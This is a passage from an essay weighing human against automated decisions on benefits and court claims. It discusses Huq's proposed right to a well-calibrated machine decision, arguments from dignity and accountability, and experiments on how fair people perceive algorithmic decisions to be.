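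*Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) describes a more basic objection from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, who argues that even a decision that seems to consider the individual is a generalisation. If a judge believes Ruth, he is relying on what he knows about juries and how honest people talk. The Dutch officials who gave a young woman a smaller grant because she could sew her own clothes may have thought they were looking closely at her circumstances, but they were probably also applying a belief about women.

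Schauer's objection makes it hard to claim that people judge individuals while models judge groups. But the judge can choose the relevant categories after hearing about Ruth's case, whereas the model's designers had to choose them before it arose.

Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a teacher who sees that a student keeps failing, asks her about it, and learns that she is caring for her siblings or has a learning disability. The teacher can extend a deadline or arrange another kind of test. A fixed standard would have penalised the student for something nobody had recorded.

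This depends on the teacher choosing to ask. She may talk to one failing student and assume that another is lazy, and the evidence from Virginia's courts suggests that sympathy can depend on race. Huq doubts that more room for empathy would help people whom officials already treat badly, since it would also leave more room for prejudice. He points out that Britain's National Health Service helped people on a huge scale without depending on each official's compassion.

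### Dignity, and someone who can answer

Some arguments for a human decider would hold even if the model improved enough to handle Ruth's case correctly. *Binary Governance*, an article on the GDPR, sets out the argument from dignity, which says that others should respect a person as whole and free, and that an automated decision threatens this by treating her as an object. On this view, the city could pay Dana and still wrong her if nobody considered her as a person.

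Solove and Matsumi (2024) answer the objection that human deciders are often careless or prejudiced by arguing that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle, and may never be. Human lives are harder to reduce to numbers than the weather is, and an agency that leaves out whatever it can't count ends up making a different decision. For example, a college that set out to decide whether a student deserves another chance may end up predicting how likely she is to pass. A model could be much better than a teacher at that prediction without being any good at judging what she deserves.

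That is probably the best argument against this section's opening assumption, because "more accurate" means little until somebody says what the right answer is. It applies less well to Dana, because whether she still had a second job in April is a question of fact, and she gains nothing from having someone weigh it morally. Solove and Matsumi also say that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output, so their argument doesn't show that having a caseworker review a score makes the decision humane.

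Dana might also want someone who understands what losing a home is like to answer for the decision. A chatbot can write a good apology, but it loses nothing if Dana is evicted. Corrêa and colleagues connect this kind of accountability with legal liability, which works by making someone compensate the victim and by discouraging others from causing similar harm. So far, only people and the organisations they run can pay compensation or be deterred in this way.

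This argument requires a responsible person, but not necessarily one who decides each case. The manager who chose the threshold of 0.60 can understand eviction and answer for it. The argument supports a human decider for each case only if people take more care when they must explain a refusal to the person in front of them. That is plausible, and a city could test it.

Huq doubts that a human decision is always more dignified. A claimant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who is in a hurry and may dislike her. He mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot whose users found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged, and suggests that people on benefits might sometimes feel the same. The comparison is only suggestive, because Woebot's users chose it and could close it at any time, while Dana has nowhere else to apply.

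### Huq's alternative

One of the cases that led Huq to the question is similar to Dana's. An automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, and she was refused federal housing assistance. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq concludes that Taylor needed a better system, although her story seems to show that everyone needs a right to a human decision.

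He first questions whether human decisions are easier to understand than a model's. We can't observe an official's reasoning directly, and if we ask for her reasons, she may not know them or may not be candid. Experts can examine a model too, by changing its inputs and seeing how its output changes. Neither is reliably more transparent.

Adding a person can also make results worse. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal judges no longer had to follow the sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and some studies found that racial gaps grew as well. Whether a difference between sentences is unjust depends on the purpose of punishment, as Huq concedes, but the racial gaps between similar defendants are harder to defend.

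People with false claims will also use a right to human review, and a reviewer can't always tell them from people like Taylor. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who object to low grades that their children deserved. If some of these parents persuade the reviewer, their appeals will add mistakes.

Huq therefore proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the system would have to avoid flawed training data and meet the usual performance standards. It would also have to respect due process, privacy and equality, so "well-calibrated" means more here than accurate probabilities. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes a broader right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

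Ruth's case shows what this right might fail to cover. The model gave her excuse a 12% chance of being good, and 12% of the excuses in her category were good, so its estimate was statistically perfect. A right to a good system protects her from a bad one, but it doesn't obviously help her if her excuse is among the 12%. Huq partly accepts this, noting that criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, which means that society already tolerates some wrongful convictions.

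But Huq's own limits on machines may still mean that a human judge should decide Ruth's case. He would not use machines where there is too little data, where what matters has no measurable proxy, or where the decision has an ethical part. The agency has no data on jurors in hotels, and whether Ruth should have begged a court officer to post a form for her is partly an ethical question. Huq and the defenders of individual justice could easily agree about her case and still disagree about the 900 ordinary requests.

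He also concedes that an agency needs evidence of what a person did before it blames them for fraud. If a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time, someone who walks past and sees blue has evidence about that moment, while its absent owner knows only the odds. Odds may be good enough for a prediction. But if an agency punished people because they resembled past fraudsters, an honest claimant could do nothing to avoid the penalty, and a dishonest one would have less reason to stop. Still, a machine could in principle have evidence of what the person did, and a human official could lack it.

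### What each side has to show

Anyone who uses cases like Ruth's to argue for a human decider needs to show that real judges recognise unusual reasons and don't introduce more mistakes than they prevent. The record of human reviewers is too mixed to assume this. It would also help to know how common such cases are and how much harm a wrong decision does.

Someone who defends human deciders on grounds of dignity doesn't have to show that they are more accurate, but does have to say how many extra mistakes dignity justifies. In the invented example, having judges decide everything leads to 30 more wrong decisions per 1,000, and the people those decisions affect have dignity too. The defender should also say why it wouldn't be enough for Dana to talk to a person who can explain the decision and take up her complaint.

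Supporters of the AI system have to show that it is more accurate on the actual legal question, not just on one that is easier to measure, and their test has to include rare cases. They also need a way for somebody like Dana to enforce a right to a good system. She can hand a letter to a caseworker, but she can't inspect the training data or pay to test the system on thousands of claims.

### What people say about being judged

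*Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (Lee, 2018) reports an online experiment on how fair people find such decisions. Participants read about four workplace decisions made by either a manager or an algorithm. For tasks that seemed mechanical, such as scheduling, they rated the two as equally fair, but for different reasons. They credited the manager's authority and the algorithm's efficiency and objectivity. For decisions that seemed to need human skills, such as hiring, they rated the algorithm as less fair.

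Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, ran three experiments on algorithmic decisions, including a refused loan, a refused promotion and a frozen bank account. They drew on research that divides perceived justice into four parts: a sound procedure, a deserved outcome, respect from the decider and an adequate explanation. Participants applied these standards to algorithms much as people do to human deciders. They complained of arbitrariness, generalisation and indignity, and some objected to basing any important decision on past data. The style of explanation mattered mainly to participants who could compare several styles.

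Every scenario in those experiments ended badly for the person in it, and the researchers varied the explanation but not who made the decision. We therefore can't tell from the complaints whether people would have felt better about the same refusal from a bank manager.

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, compared full automation with a person and an algorithm working together. They interviewed 21 people who let homes to tourists, then asked 223 participants about a city that looks for illegal holiday rentals. Participants thought the combination was more able and more benevolent than the algorithm alone, and an exploratory analysis suggested they also thought it had more integrity. Whether the model used fixed rules or probabilities made no clear difference.

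People who saw the decider as able and honest also rated the process as fairer. The analysis suggests that human involvement improved fairness ratings by making the decider seem more able and honest. This is weaker evidence than a direct test, because the same participants gave both sets of ratings.

Earlier results were less clear. Yurrita and colleagues cite two experiments that found no significant difference between full automation and human supervision. The supervisor checked every decision in one experiment and only the uncertain ones in the other. In a 2021 study by Rosanna Nagtegaal, having a person weigh an algorithm's advice could make the procedure seem fairer for simple tasks. For complex tasks, people preferred this arrangement to a human alone only when they saw the two side by side.

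### The decider or the outcome?

People like decisions that favor them, so a fair comparison has to vary the outcome and the decider separately. Suppose applicants give these fairness ratings out of ten.

| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides | 8 | 4 |
| A model decides | 7 | 5 |

If approved applicants rate people's decisions 8 for fairness and the model's 7, while refused applicants rate them 4 and 5, an experiment that refuses everyone would find the model fairer by one point, and one that approves everyone would find people fairer by one point. A survey of real applicants could be even more misleading, because people and the model may approve different shares of applicants. If people approve 80% and the model approves 40%, the average ratings are 7.2 and 5.8. If both approved 60%, the averages would be 6.4 and 6.2, so most of the apparent preference for people would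 come from their higher approval rate.

In six experiments with 2,794 people, those who faced an unfavourable decision thought it was fairer and reacted less negatively when it came from an AI than when it came from a human. Perhaps a refusal from a person feels more like a personal judgement.

Most studies that compare human deciders with full automation have nevertheless found that participants consider the humans fairer. Yurrita and colleagues report two explanations from this research. Participants think people can consider things that nobody can put into numbers, which is close to the argument from individual justice. They also expect to have a better chance of persuading a person than an automated system, but this is a hope for a better outcome that even an applicant with a weak case can have.

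None of these experiments used a language model that could discuss a refusal with the applicant. People may feel differently about a system that asks Ruth what happened and replies to her answer. The Regulatory Review suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade and could even become a demand for decisions by AI.

### Why perceptions matter even when they are wrong

People who read a short description can't know how often the city accuses the wrong person. If Dana's city adds a friendly caseworker who approves whatever the model recommends, claimants may well rate the process as fairer, even though the same claims are refused. Binns and colleagues have a similar worry about explanations, which could make a decision seem more just than it is if their style plays on people's biases. People can also distrust a system that treats them better than officials did.

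An accurate system helps nobody if public opposition stops a city from using it. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, had a model that was very good at finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city went back to having people choose where to dig, and its crews found defective pipes far less often. Resistance could be stronger to a model that refuses benefits, because it judges people rather than pipes.

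The psychologist Tom Tyler and others have found that people who feel an official listened to them are more likely to obey the law afterwards, although later researchers have questioned the evidence. Dana may be more willing to accept a correct refusal, or to send in the missing document, if she has spoken to someone. That could be a good reason to offer her a meeting with a caseworker even if such meetings rarely change the result. The city would have to tell her beforehand that they rarely do, because she will otherwise arrive believing that the caseworker can pay her.
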